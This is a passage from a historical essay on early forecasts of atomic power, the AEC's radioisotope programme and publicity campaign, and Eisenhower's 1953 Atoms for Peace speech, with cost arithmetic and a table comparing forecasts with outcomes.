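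Beyond that, the committee thought the future of atomic power depended on the price of uranium and on breeding, which means running a reactor so that it makes more fissile material than it uses. If uranium was cheap and breeding practicable, atomic power might grow as large as the coal industry or larger, with lower fuel costs. If not, it could not compete with coal in the United States except where coal was expensive to transport or where a lighter fuel was worth paying more for. Nobody yet knew enough to predict which would happen. Breeding was possible in theory, but its engineering difficulties were "enormous", because it is hard to design a reactor that both wastes few neutrons and produces a lot of power from a given amount of fuel.

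In either case, an atomic station would cost substantially more to build than a coal station of the same capacity. Even under the most favourable circumstances, the committee did not see how nuclear fuel could replace "any considerable portion of the present power supply of the world" in less than twenty years.

In 1945, Fermi, Oppenheimer and their two colleagues had seen no significant limit in the supply or cost of the basic materials. Fermi and Oppenheimer had since become more cautious, and now thought that the cost of uranium might decide whether atomic power could compete at all. The AEC was already offering guaranteed prices and a $10,000 bonus for new high-grade ore, and was receiving several hundred inquiries a week. Prospectors later found a great deal of uranium, so this worry proved excessive. Most power reactors now run on slightly enriched uranium and do not breed, which is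 roughly what the committee had recommended if ore proved plentiful.

Lilienthal, the AEC chairman, was less careful than the advisers whose advice he had just published. They had said that atomic power would take at least twenty years to provide any considerable supply. In December 1948, he said that an emergency atomic plant might produce electricity within three years and that similar plants would supply "a sizable percentage" of electricity within twenty, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Atom Electricity in Three Years?* (1948).

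Conant was more doubtful about atomic power than his colleagues. In the early 1950s he told a convention of chemists in New York how he imagined the year 2000, and Time reported the speech. In his account, the world had avoided atomic war by "the narrowest of margins", atomic energy had been a disappointment, and solar energy had become cheap and inexhaustible.

### Pellets and home generators

Newspaper readers in 1945 had read about a very different future. In *Atomic energy in the coming era*, Dietz (1945) promised that motorists would drive for a year on a pellet of atomic fuel the size of a vitamin pill. John J. O'Neill, science editor of the *New York Herald Tribune*, published a similarly hopeful popular book, *Almighty Atom*, that year.

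Dietz had the energy about right. A gram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹⁰ joules if every nucleus splits, roughly as much as 600 US gallons of petrol and enough for a year of ordinary driving. But a gram is far below the critical mass, so the car would have to carry far more fuel than it burned. It would also need a shield thick enough to stop the neutrons and gamma rays, which would weigh many tons however little fuel the reactor used. A ship can carry that weight, and a power station does not need to move. The AEC and the US Air Force spent years trying to fit a reactor into an aircraft, until President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961.

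Hugo Gernsback, who edited *Radio-Craft* and had founded the first science-fiction magazine, went well beyond Dietz. In *Atomic Energy and Radio*, Gernsback (1945) predicted that a silent atomic generator in the living room would make an electricity subscription unnecessary. People would carry smaller generators to heat or cool their clothes, and talk to distant friends on atomic-powered "wrist-talkies". He expected all this to take a few generations. He knew about radiation, but thought that lead or similar insulation would deal with it. He also believed that scientists only needed the right "primer" to release the energy in a stone, a coin or a piece of wood. No such primer exists for fission, which depends on a few kinds of heavy nuclei that release spare neutrons when they split.

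Politicians made comparable promises. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, quotes Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming, who thought atomic energy might bring greater freedom from toil, hunger and disease than people had dared dream of. It also quotes the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who combined warning and promise when he told a Senate committee in December 1945 that atomic power "can cure as well as kill" and could enrich a region as well as devastate it. According to the book, even the most enthusiastic promoters accepted that the peaceful uses would take many years to develop.

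Not every journalist exaggerated. Twelve days after Hiroshima, Science News published *Cars Will Run on Gas, Not Atomic Power* (1945).

### Strauss and "too cheap to meter"

The most famous forecast came in 1954 from Lewis Strauss, the financier who by then chaired the AEC. He told a meeting of science writers that it was not too much to expect that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter", know of great regional famines only from history, travel at great speed with little danger, and live much longer. He called this a forecast "for an age of peace", so it depended on peace, as the forecasts by Franck's committee and Woodbury had.

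Strauss did not say where the electricity would come from. Supporters of nuclear power have since argued that he meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, and that fission reactors therefore cannot be blamed for failing to deliver. Thomas Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examines this claim in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The fullest version of the argument appeared in a 1980 article by the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, which drew on the opinions of a biographer, former AEC staff and Strauss's son. Strauss championed Project Sherwood, the AEC's fusion programme, but he could not have named it in 1954 because it was still secret.

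Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to show that he was secretly referring to fusion. The staff who suggested material for the speech wrote about the AEC's civilian reactors, including the planned station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and Strauss talked at length about fission. A few days later, on *Meet the Press*, reporters asked him about the phrase and about "commercial power from atomic piles". He replied that his children and grandchildren would have power that, like water, was too cheap to be metered, that the day might be "close at hand", and that he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a "very" long-range prospect and stressed the word.

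The broadcast seems close to decisive, because the reporters asked Strauss about reactors and he answered without correcting them. The argument from secrecy is weaker, because he would have had to leave fusion out of the speech whether or not he was thinking of it. Physicists did not have strong hopes for fusion either. In 1947 Oppenheimer told the UN committee that every month or so someone came round with a scheme for getting energy from light nuclei. He said the ones he had heard would not work, though no law of nature ruled out the idea.

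Strauss's defenders have a stronger case when they say he was speaking for himself. He told the science writers that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions, but that as a person he had "no such inhibition". James Ramey, a later AEC commissioner, said that nobody had taken the statement very seriously. But William Laurence of the *New York Times* evidently did, since he featured the phrase prominently in his articles and wrote that all signs pointed to nuclear fuel so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric stations could compete with it.

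The power companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill, and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make bills harder to explain. Like Langer in 1940, Laurence and Strauss mistakenly treated the price of fuel as if it were the price of electricity.

### Why free fuel does not make electricity free

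A power company spends much of its money on a station before it sells any electricity. It has to recover that money, with interest, over the life of the station, whatever the fuel costs. The cost of a kilowatt-hour as it leaves the station is

cost = (r × K) ÷ h + m + f

where *K* is the price of building one kilowatt of capacity, *r* is the share of that price the company has to recover each year for interest, depreciation and taxes, *h* is the number of hours a year the station runs at full output, *m* is the cost of wages and maintenance, and *f* is the cost of fuel. Free fuel makes *f* zero and does nothing to the other terms.

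Round figures, roughly right for an American station in the early 1950s, show how much this matters. The example assumes that *r* is 12 per cent, *h* is 7,000 hours, and the atomic station costs twice as much to build as the coal station. The costs below are in mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour.

| | Coal station | Atomic station with free fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building one kilowatt | $150 | $300 |
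| Capital charge | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Wages and maintenance | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fuel | 3.5 | 0 |
| Total | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even with free fuel, the company would save only one mill per kilowatt-hour, and it would save nothing if the atomic station cost about $350 a kilowatt to build. American households in the mid-1950s paid somewhat under 30 mills per kilowatt-hour, much of it for the wires, transformers and offices between them and the station, so a saving of one mill would have cut their bills by less than 4 per cent.

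Strauss's comparison with water makes his forecast a little more sensible than its reputation suggests. A town that does not meter its water still charges for it, usually a flat fee, and a company that could generate extra electricity for almost nothing could do the same. But even if its fuel were free, the company would have reason to meter, because customers who paid nothing for extra electricity would use more of it, many of them at the same hour of the evening, and the company would have to build more power stations to meet the demand.

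Economists had studied the subject before Strauss spoke. Schurr and Marschak directed a study for the Cowles Commission, a group of mathematical economists at the University of Chicago, published as *Economic aspects of atomic power* (1950). It compared atomic with conventional power, then considered what atomic power might do for particular industries and for economic development. *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, had already summarised some of the results. It identified capital charges as a significant part of the cost of atomic power, and natural uranium or thorium as an insignificant part.

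The industries in the study included aluminium, chlorine and caustic soda, phosphate fertiliser, cement, brick, flat glass, and iron and steel, along with railways and home heating. Some stood to gain much more than others from cheaper electricity. An aluminium smelter of that period used roughly ten kilowatt-hours to make a pound of metal, so each tenth of a cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour saved about a cent a pound, a useful sum when aluminium sold for less than 20 cents a pound. Brickworks and home furnaces mainly needed heat and burned fuel on the spot, so atomic electricity would have had to be cheap enough to replace their coal or oil altogether.

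Atomic power could also supply regions with no coal and no rivers to dam, which had more to hope for from it than a coal-rich area such as Pittsburgh. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers had calculated that a pound of natural uranium would yield about 100,000 kilowatt-hours of heat if a reactor used only 1 per cent of it, as much as about 14 tons of coal. Transport therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of atomic fuel, and a station can stand far from any mine.

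### How the forecasts turned out

In December 1951 engineers at the AEC's test site in Idaho lit four light bulbs with electricity from an experimental reactor. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on atomic power in January 1955. Shippingport, the first full-scale American atomic station built for civilian electricity, began supplying the Pittsburgh area in December 1957.

The submarine came before the power station partly because the government put its military needs first. In *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history for 1947 to 1952, Hewlett and Duncan (1972) describe an "inexorable shift" in the commission's aims from hopes for the peaceful atom towards national security. Mazuzan and Walker found that the AEC postponed major civilian work until the weapons programme was on a sound footing. The Navy also had good reason to pay for an expensive reactor, because a submarine whose engines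 need no air can stay underwater for weeks.

Atomic electricity spread slowly at first and then quickly. International Energy Agency figures in IndexMundi's *World* put its share of the world's electricity at 2.0 per cent in 1971, 6.8 per cent in 1977, 14.4 per cent in 1986 and a peak of 17.6 per cent in 1996. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, but this was only 9 per cent of the total because other sources had grown faster. The association represents the industry, but Green (2026), an anti-nuclear campaigner, gives the same share for 2025 and almost the same peak in *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*, so the figures are not in dispute.

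| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Langer, 1940 | Uranium too cheap to charge for, and no more wars | Neither happened |
| Scientific Panel, 1945 | Demonstration units within a few years and large units in the near future | First electricity after six years, Shippingport after twelve |
| Scientific Panel, 1945 | A supplement to coal and oil, with no basis for atomic cars or aircraft | Correct |
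| Dietz, 1945 | A year's driving on a pellet | No atomic cars |
| Gernsback, 1945 | Home generators within a few generations | None after 81 years |
| Einstein, 1945 | No great boon for a long time, but atomic cars or aircraft eventually | Correct on the first, wrong so far on the second |
| Oppenheimer, April 1947 | Usable electricity within five years | December 1951, after four years and eight months |
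| Oppenheimer, April 1947 | Special uses in ten to twenty years | *Nautilus*, after less than eight |
| Oppenheimer, April 1947 | A substantial supplement in thirty to fifty years | 6.8 per cent of electricity in 1977, 17.6 per cent in 1996 |
| General Advisory Committee, July 1948 | No considerable share of world power within twenty years | 2.0 per cent of electricity in 1971 |
| Lilienthal, December 1948 | An emergency plant within three years and a sizable percentage within twenty | Four light bulbs after three years, 2.0 per cent in 1971 |
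| Conant, early 1950s | A disappointment by 2000, with cheap solar power instead | About a sixth of electricity in 2000; cheap solar power came later |
| Strauss, 1954 | Electricity too cheap to meter for the next generation | Utilities still meter it |

Oppenheimer's record is the best of these, and his main error was to expect ship propulsion too late. His third forecast looks a little better than it should, because "substantial" is vague and he was talking about the world's general power resources, which might mean all energy rather than electricity alone. Atomic power's share of all energy has always been much smaller than its share of electricity. The General Advisory Committee's forecast was easy to get right, since a person who thought that atomic power would never amount to anything would have been right too.

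None of these scientists foresaw that atomic power would reach a sixth of the world's electricity and then lose half its share. Conant came nearest, though he wrongly thought oil and gas would run out by 2000 and expected cheap solar power too early. But Lempriere (2026) reports in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* that renewables overtook coal in 2025 as the world's largest source of electricity, and that solar output grew by 30 per cent that year.

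### Why the warners promised less

There are exceptions on both sides. Szilard warned as gravely as anyone but had little doubt that atomic power would eventually displace other fuels in American power stations. Weinberg promised that atomic power would enrich regions, and Laurence wrote vividly about ruin. Lilienthal wanted the bomb under international control and expected atomic power sooner than his advisers did. The General Advisory Committee was cautious only about dates and costs. Its favourable case was an atomic industry bigger than coal.

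Expertise explains only part of the pattern. The men who had built reactors knew about shielding, critical mass and the shortage of fuel, and Gernsback plainly did not. But in 1940 Langer was a trained physicist, and Roberts and Kuper, who had no better information than he did, reached the opposite conclusion.

Scientists who warned of the danger may also have played down the benefits to keep attention on it. Einstein came close to admitting this when he wrote that it was perhaps well that atomic energy should be a menace. But this does not explain Oppenheimer's forecast of April 1947, when he told the committee considering a version of the control plan he had helped write that atomic power was thirty to fifty years away. He had good reason to make it sound close and valuable, because the plan relied on the benefits to attract support.

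## Radioisotopes and the official campaign for hope

In April 1947, when Oppenheimer told the UN committee that atomic power was decades from mattering much, the AEC was already selling radioisotopes. It sent out 155 shipments from Oak Ridge that month, nearly twice as many as in January. For the rest of the 1940s, radioisotopes were the only part of atomic plenty that officials could deliver. They were the best evidence Lilienthal had when he tried to persuade Americans that atomic energy meant more than the bomb.

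### From the reactor to the hospital

The isotopes came from the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, which engineers had built in 1943 to make plutonium on a trial scale for the bomb project. Project scientists who wanted civilian uses for atomic energy had proposed that the government turn it into a supplier for laboratories and hospitals. Workers put a target material in aluminium cans, set the cans in a graphite block and pushed the block into the middle of the reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission explained that phosphorus-32, one of the isotopes most in demand, could come from either of two targets:

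phosphorus-31 + neutron → phosphorus-32

sulphur-32 + neutron → phosphorus-32 + proton

The first reaction gave a weak product because only a few of the phosphorus atoms absorbed a neutron, and chemists could not separate them from the rest. With the second reaction, they could extract almost pure phosphorus-32 from the sulphur, just as they extracted plutonium from uranium. A few other isotopes, such as iodine-131, were among the fragments of split uranium nuclei.

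Before the war, physicists had made radioisotopes in cyclotrons, machines that fire fast charged particles at a target. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) estimated that making a millicurie of carbon-14, a standard small quantity, would cost about $1,000,000 that way. The AEC was selling the same amount, made in a reactor, for $50. A year later it reported that the reactor had made more than 200 millicuries in a few weeks for about $10,000, and that matching this with cyclotrons would have cost well over $100 million. These figures roughly support the earlier comparison. The $50 price included none of the cost of the reactor, which the army had built for the bomb, and the AEC acknowledged that its prices amounted to a subsidy.

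Half of any batch of sodium-24 decays in under fifteen hours, so the staff at Oak Ridge booked space on airliners and told customers the hour of delivery. They shipped isotopes that gave off penetrating radiation in packages of steel, lead and wood that usually weighed between 100 and 150 pounds.

The first shipment took place on 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. It contained carbon-14 for a cancer hospital in St. Louis, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge X-10*. Angela Creager's *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (2009) describes officials handing it over in front of the reactor while dozens of newspapermen took notes and photographs. By the end of June 1948 Oak Ridge had made 3,136 shipments to 236 American institutions. Creager's *Life Atomic* (2013) puts the total at nearly 64,000 by 1955.

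### What the tracers showed

Many of the early customers wanted radioisotopes as tracers. A biologist who fed sugar to a rat could not tell how much of the carbon in its liver had come from the sugar, because all carbon is chemically alike. If the sugar contained carbon-14, a Geiger counter could detect the carbon that came from it. In a millicurie, 37 million atoms decay every second. If an experimenter divided a millicurie among a million rats, 37 atoms would still decay each second in each rat, which the AEC said was enough to detect.

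Physiologists had once pictured the body as an engine, a fairly fixed structure that burned food and sometimes needed repairs. Tracer experiments, which had begun before the war, showed that muscle, bone and even teeth were constantly breaking down and rebuilding. When researchers injected salt labelled with sodium-24, some of it reached the skin as sweat in less than a minute. Doctors at the University of California used the same isotope to see how well blood reached patients' hands and feet, and relied on the results when deciding whether and where to amputate.

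Agronomists labelled fertiliser with phosphorus-32 and found that corn used phosphorus mainly early in its growth, while potatoes used it all season. This was useful because American farmers were spending half a billion dollars a year on fertiliser. But in July 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission conceded that isotope research had not yet produced larger harvests, because there had not been time.

### Where the cures fell short

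In 1945 Oppenheimer and his three fellow advisers had thought the greatest benefit of atomic energy might be a treatment for cancer, but the early results were best for other diseases.

To treat a disease from inside the body, an isotope has to collect in the diseased tissue and mostly stay out of the rest. Iodine does this unusually well. A normal thyroid gland takes up about 80 times as much of it as any other tissue, and an overactive thyroid takes up even more. When a patient with toxic goitre swallowed iodine-131, the gland could receive at least 100 times as much radiation as the rest of the body. The Mayo Clinic reported success in 80 per cent of its cases. Phosphorus collects less selectively in bone marrow and other blood-forming tissues, and many medical centres considered phosphorus-32 the best treatment for polycythemia, an excess of red blood cells.

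Doctors hoped to treat thyroid cancer and leukaemia with the same two isotopes. But cancerous thyroid tissue often took up less iodine than healthy tissue, so much of the radiation went to the wrong cells. In leukaemia, phosphorus-32 only relieved symptoms. It was generally no better than X-rays, although it was easier to give and did not cause radiation sickness. The AEC supplied three isotopes free for cancer research and wrote that effective treatment would have to wait for a better understanding of how the body works.

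Some of the hopes were eventually fulfilled. Researchers in the 1940s found that thyroid cancers absorbed more iodine once surgeons had removed the healthy gland or radiation had disabled it, and radioactive iodine became a standard treatment for some of these cancers. From 1951 hospitals also used cobalt-60, made in reactors, to irradiate tumours from outside the body. These were important additions to radiotherapy, but they fell well short of the end of cancer that Woodbury was still predicting in 1955.

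### Isotopes as diplomacy

By the middle of 1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled foreign orders for radioisotopes, 73 of them for medical research and treatment. The General Advisory Committee wanted the AEC to fill them. Strauss, then one of the five commissioners, objected that the agency could not control where the isotopes went after they left the country. Creager writes that none of the isotopes on the proposed list could directly help anyone build a bomb, but that foreign scientists would gain experience by using them.

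The other four commissioners outvoted Strauss in August, arguing that a refusal would hand unfriendly countries a "propaganda weapon". According to an AEC memorandum, the orders would also show which foreign scientists were busy with harmless research. If an expected name was missing, the government might ask what that person was doing instead. Foreign customers also had to let qualified scientists from any country visit their laboratories. When Truman announced the exports to a cancer congress in September, he spoke only of international cooperation in medical and biological research.

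The exports caused trouble for Lilienthal in 1949, when Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused him of "incredible mismanagement". One charge concerned a single millicurie of radioactive iron, which the AEC had sent to a Norwegian military laboratory for research on steel. Strauss publicly sided with Hickenlooper. Oppenheimer testified that isotopes were about as useful as a shovel for the military development of atomic energy.

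### Lilienthal's campaign

Lilienthal chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from January 1947 to February 1950 and had few people to help him with publicity. According to the commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948), the public information staff consisted of four professionals in Washington and one at each of five field offices. In 1947 the Washington office issued 75 statements to the press and radio. The commissioners and their staff could accept only a small fraction of their speaking invitations, and they wanted newspapers, schools and civic groups to do most of the public education.

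Several organisations were willing to help. The country's secondary-school principals planned a programme of school and community education called "Operation Atomic Vision", and the AEC's information director sat on its advisory committee. Textbook publishers formed their own committee. The AEC's public education office at Oak Ridge asked for a comic-book history of nuclear energy, which appeared as General Electric's *Adventures Inside the Atom* (1948).

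Exhibitions also introduced the public to atomic energy. In May 1948, visitors to a three-day atomic energy fair in Miamisburg, Ohio, watched a simplified demonstration of fission, pictured in the New York Journal-American's *Demonstration of Bombardment of Atomic Nucleus* (1948). The AEC was building a laboratory in the town and later used it to make neutron sources for triggering bombs. In August a larger show, "Man and the Atom", opened at Grand Central Palace in New York. According to Comics Kingdom's *Dagwood Splits the Atom* (2012), the newspaper syndicate King Features had its cartoon characters explain atomic power for the atomic show at the city's Golden Jubilee that year, which led to a comic book. General Groves wrote the preface, and school students received free copies.

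Lilienthal was fairly cautious about atomic power in these years. In October 1947 he told the Detroit Economic Club that the first commercially practical atomic power plant was "not just around the corner, not around two corners". He cited a common estimate that a useful demonstration plant would take eight to ten years, and his advisers expected any considerable supply of power to take even longer.

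He was bolder about the public mood. In March 1950, a few weeks after leaving office, he told about 1,800 people in Boston that Americans thought only of the bomb when they heard the word "atom", as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Lilienthal Calls for Optimism, Hits Fear in Speech on Atomic Energy*. At New York's Town Hall he answered four atomic scientists, Szilard among them, who had warned that radiation from hydrogen bombs could kill the human race. Time's *Cult of Doom* quotes him as saying that he knew in detail how destructive atomic bombs were, but wanted to counteract the "hopelessness and futility and confusion" that such predictions had encouraged. (He later recanted much of his optimism about the peaceful atom.)

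### Where the money went

In 1947 about 70 per cent of the AEC's construction spending and about 80 per cent of its operating spending went to production, which mostly meant making fissile material. Nearly all of that material was for bombs, since there were no power stations to fuel. The full share for weapons was probably higher, because the commissioners counted weapons research at Los Alamos separately. They expected the expansion of the Hanford plutonium works to cost more than the original plant had.

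Hewlett and Duncan report that the AEC's director of research had only $10 million for fiscal year 1948, 4 per cent of the $250 million in new money that Truman had requested for the agency. The commissioners themselves said that isotopes cost "a very small fraction" of the whole programme.

The AEC stated these priorities openly. Congress had made defence the "paramount objective", and the commissioners repeated the phrase in their reports. In the foreword to the July 1948 report, they described isotopes as by-products of work on weapons, fissile material and reactors. But they gave four pages to that spring's weapons tests and more than thirty to isotopes, and all five appendices were also about isotopes.

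Secrecy partly explains why the AEC's reports emphasised benefits. The AEC could list every hospital that had bought iodine-131, but it could not disclose how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making more, so even a candid official would have had to write mainly about benefits. Readers still learned a great deal about a small part of the programme and very little about the largest part.

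### Truman's statement of July 1948

Truman issued a statement on 24 July 1948, the day the report came out and a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Truman (1948) said the Pacific tests had shown beyond question that the country's position in atomic weapons was "substantially improved", and that this vindicated civilian control of atomic energy. He insisted that civilians keep custody of the bombs, which the armed forces wanted. He then praised the prospects of atomic energy for farms, factories and public health, and ended by calling it "a fearful instrument of destruction and a wonderful invitation to progress through peace".

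The last phrase still makes progress depend on peace, as Franck's committee had. But the committee thought bombs and peaceful uses competed for the same material, while Truman presented both as achievements of one well-run agency.

He also said that the government's fissile material and production facilities were "being used, on an increasing scale", to find applications in industry, agriculture and public health. This was misleading. One ageing reactor at Oak Ridge made nearly all the isotopes that the AEC distributed. The AEC spent most of its money on much larger plants that made material for bombs.

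### Correction or cover

One can read the campaign as an honest attempt to inform a public that knew only about the bomb. Hundreds of laboratories and hospitals were using the isotopes. The AEC also published disappointing results, including those for leukaemia and thyroid cancer, which would have been odd if it only wanted to distract people.

A less flattering reading is that the benefits served as cover for weapons production, and Creager's research gives this some support. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, she found that the AEC saw civilian isotopes as a way to "de-link atomic energy from war" in people's minds. The International Disarmament Institute argues that officials and experts cared more about calming the public than telling it the whole truth. It quotes Philip Morse, the director of Brookhaven, who said in January 1948 that atomic policy "must be decided by a well-informed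 public". Morse may have been sincere, but the public did not know the size of the arsenal and so could hardly make an informed decision about enlarging it.

Calling isotopes a "cover" for the weapons program is fairer if the word means justification than if it means concealment, because anyone who read the reports of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could learn that weapons came first. In the AEC's report of February 1948, the commissioners wrote that if atomic energy had produced nothing but isotopes, the gains in knowledge would still have balanced its cost within a few years. Even if that was true of the money already spent, it was no reason to spend more on bombs. Isotopes were a very good reason to have the reactor at Oak Ridge but no reason to expand Hanford, because a country needed only a modest reactor to make them. Canada, which had no bombs, was soon selling isotopes abroad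 with fewer restrictions than the AEC imposed.

Most of what Lilienthal and his colleagues said about isotopes was accurate. The campaign misled people mainly by making an agency that chiefly produced weapons seem about equally devoted to medicine and farming. That impression became harder to sustain after the Soviet test of August 1949. Creager writes that as the arms race intensified, the new era of peaceful uses that isotopes had stood for began to look like a mirage. In January 1950, two weeks before Lilienthal left office, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

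## Atoms for Peace, 1953 to 1957

After Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, secrecy law made it hard for scientists to warn the public. Those who knew the size of the American arsenal could not disclose it, and everyone else could only guess. Oppenheimer spent his last year as an influential adviser trying to change this. He wanted the government to tell Americans how dangerous the arms race had become, and he did not pair that warning with a promise of benefits. Eisenhower's staff added the benefits later because they could not write a bearable speech without them.

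### The disarmament panel and the two scorpions

In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament. The Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list five members: Oppenheimer, who chaired the panel; Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war; Allen Dulles of the CIA; and the heads of Dartmouth College and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their subject had changed since 1946. According to the lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), the worry after the Soviet test was when Moscow might have enough weapons to knock out the United States.

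The panel reported in January 1953, just as Eisenhower took office. Its members saw little chance of a disarmament treaty. They recommended candour with the American public, more openness with allies, better defences against air attack, less reliance on the UN disarmament talks, and better communication with the Soviet government.

Oppenheimer made as much of this public as he could in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, which the journal *Foreign Affairs* published that July. He said he had to reveal the nature of the arms race "without revealing anything". He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind in atomic weapons, and that its programme was perhaps half the size the American one had been four years earlier. He thought this lead would be little comfort within ten years, because the 20,000th American bomb would not offset the 2,000th Soviet one. (The United States passed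 20,000 warheads in 1961, at about the time the Soviet Union, by later estimates, passed 2,000.) He expected that each power would soon be able to end the other's civilisation, and compared them to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only by risking its own life.

Oppenheimer argued that secrecy led to bad planning, because even officials who knew the facts could find nobody to discuss them with. An Air Defense Command officer had told him, or someone he trusted, that the policy was to protect the bombers and not really the country. The head of the Air Force thought his service might, with luck, intercept 20 or 30 per cent of an attack. Oppenheimer believed secrecy also left the public unable to form an opinion. Former President Truman had publicly doubted that the Soviet Union had a bomb, despite having seen the intelligence, and General Groves, who had not seen it,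 shared his doubt. Oppenheimer thought the Soviet government already knew roughly how many weapons the United States had, so secrecy mainly kept the information from Americans and their allies. He wanted the government to publish approximate numbers, the effects of the weapons, and how both were likely to change over the next few years.

Oppenheimer wrote nothing about atomic plenty in the article's eleven pages, whether power stations, isotopes or cures. This fits the distrust of such talk that he had shown in 1945.

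### From Operation Candor to a hopeful proposal

Eisenhower liked the idea of a frank speech. The National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and military policy, took up the plan in the spring of 1953 under the name Operation Candor. C. D. Jackson, a former magazine executive who advised Eisenhower on psychological warfare, took on the drafting.

Jackson's drafts described a Soviet attack on American cities and then an American attack on Soviet ones. The staff called them the "Bang! Bang!" papers. Eisenhower complained that the drafts would frighten people without giving them hope. On 12 August the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some thermonuclear fuel, so an honest draft would have to be even bleaker.

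In early September, Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each give the United Nations some fissile material for peaceful use. Robert Cutler, his national security assistant, passed the idea to Strauss, the AEC chairman, in a memorandum listed in the Department of State's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*. Cutler added that the amount could be one that the United States could easily spare but the Soviet Union would find hard to match.

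Strauss was lukewarm about the proposal. He replied on 17 September that it deserved more study but that nobody knew enough about Soviet stockpiles and production to make it practical for the time being, according to an archive's description of *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (Strauss, 1953). He and Jackson nevertheless worked on it through the autumn. The fifth draft, dated 28 November, was still top secret and covered in handwritten changes, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's page on *Draft of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Address to the United Nations* (Eisenhower, 1953).

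This history supports Boyer's account of atomic hope as a painkiller, except that in this case a few officials decided in advance how much fear the public could take and added hope to accompany it. Oppenheimer had considered and rejected the worry that the facts might cause despair. He wrote that the country could not really survive "if we are afraid of our people".

On 3 December 1953, five days before the Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information while they looked into charges against him.

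### What Eisenhower told the United Nations

Eisenhower spoke to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. In the Eisenhower Library's *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953), the warning comes first. He said he had to use the language of atomic warfare, which he would have preferred never to use after a life in the army, and then gave these facts:

- The United States had carried out 42 test explosions since July 1945.
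- Its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and hydrogen weapons were in the range of millions of tons of TNT.
- Its stockpile exceeded many times over the explosive power of every bomb and shell that all sides had used in the Second World War.
- One air group could deliver more destructive power than all the bombs that fell on Britain in that war.
- Atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American armed forces.

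The figures are accurate. In November 1952 the United States had tested a fission bomb with a yield of about 500,000 tons of TNT, 25 times the 20,000 tons of the early bombs. Germany dropped or fired roughly 75,000 tons of explosive at Britain, about the yield of four bombs of the 1945 type.

Eisenhower then explained why the American lead offered no safety. The Soviet Union also knew how to make atomic weapons, other countries would eventually learn, and a superior arsenal could not prevent the damage from a surprise attack. Some bombs would get through any defence. Much of this is Oppenheimer's argument, and Eisenhower's "two atomic colossi" eyeing each other across a trembling world resemble Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle.

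Eisenhower's speech gave comparisons, although Oppenheimer had asked for numbers. The omission was deliberate policy. *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (Lay, 1953) sets out rules that Eisenhower approved in the same week as the speech. They allowed officials to give allied governments better information about the effects and uses of atomic weapons, but not to disclose the size of the American stockpile. Listeners in New York learned that the arsenal was enormous and growing daily, but could not tell whether it held five hundred bombs or five thousand.

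After describing the colossi, Eisenhower changed direction. He said that stopping there would mean accepting the probability of "civilization destroyed", and that he wanted to lead people out of a "dark chamber of horrors into the light". After a passage on Germany, Austria and Korea he came to the peaceful atom, about which he was much less careful than he had been about weapons. He said that peaceful power was "no dream of the future" and that the capability was already "here--now--today". But in December 1953 no country had an atomic power station. American engineers had lit some light bulbs in Idaho and run a prototype of the *Nautilus* reactor on land. Eisenhower also suggested that if the world's scientists had enough fissile material to experiment with, power would rapidly become universal and economic. But a gift of uranium would do little to remove the obstacles that the AEC's advisers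 had listed in 1948.

Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved" contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an International Atomic Energy Agency under the United Nations. He said the early contributions would be small. The agency would store the material safely and share it out for medicine, farming and especially electricity in "power-starved areas". The plan's advantage was that countries could start without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, the issue on which the 1946 talks had broken down.

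Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to approve any plan that would encourage research into peaceful uses of nuclear material, begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles, show that the great powers cared more about human aspirations than armaments, and open a new channel for talks.

### Why the pool could not shrink the stockpiles

Eisenhower reasoned that every kilogram in the bank would be a kilogram that nobody could put in a bomb. This is true, but whether the stockpiles shrink depends on how fast the countries make more. If a country starts the year with a stock *S* of fissile material, produces *p* and contributes *c*, then

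stock at the end of the year = S + p − c

The stock falls only if *c* is larger than *p*. Eisenhower proposed no limit on production, and the AEC was greatly expanding its plants at the time.

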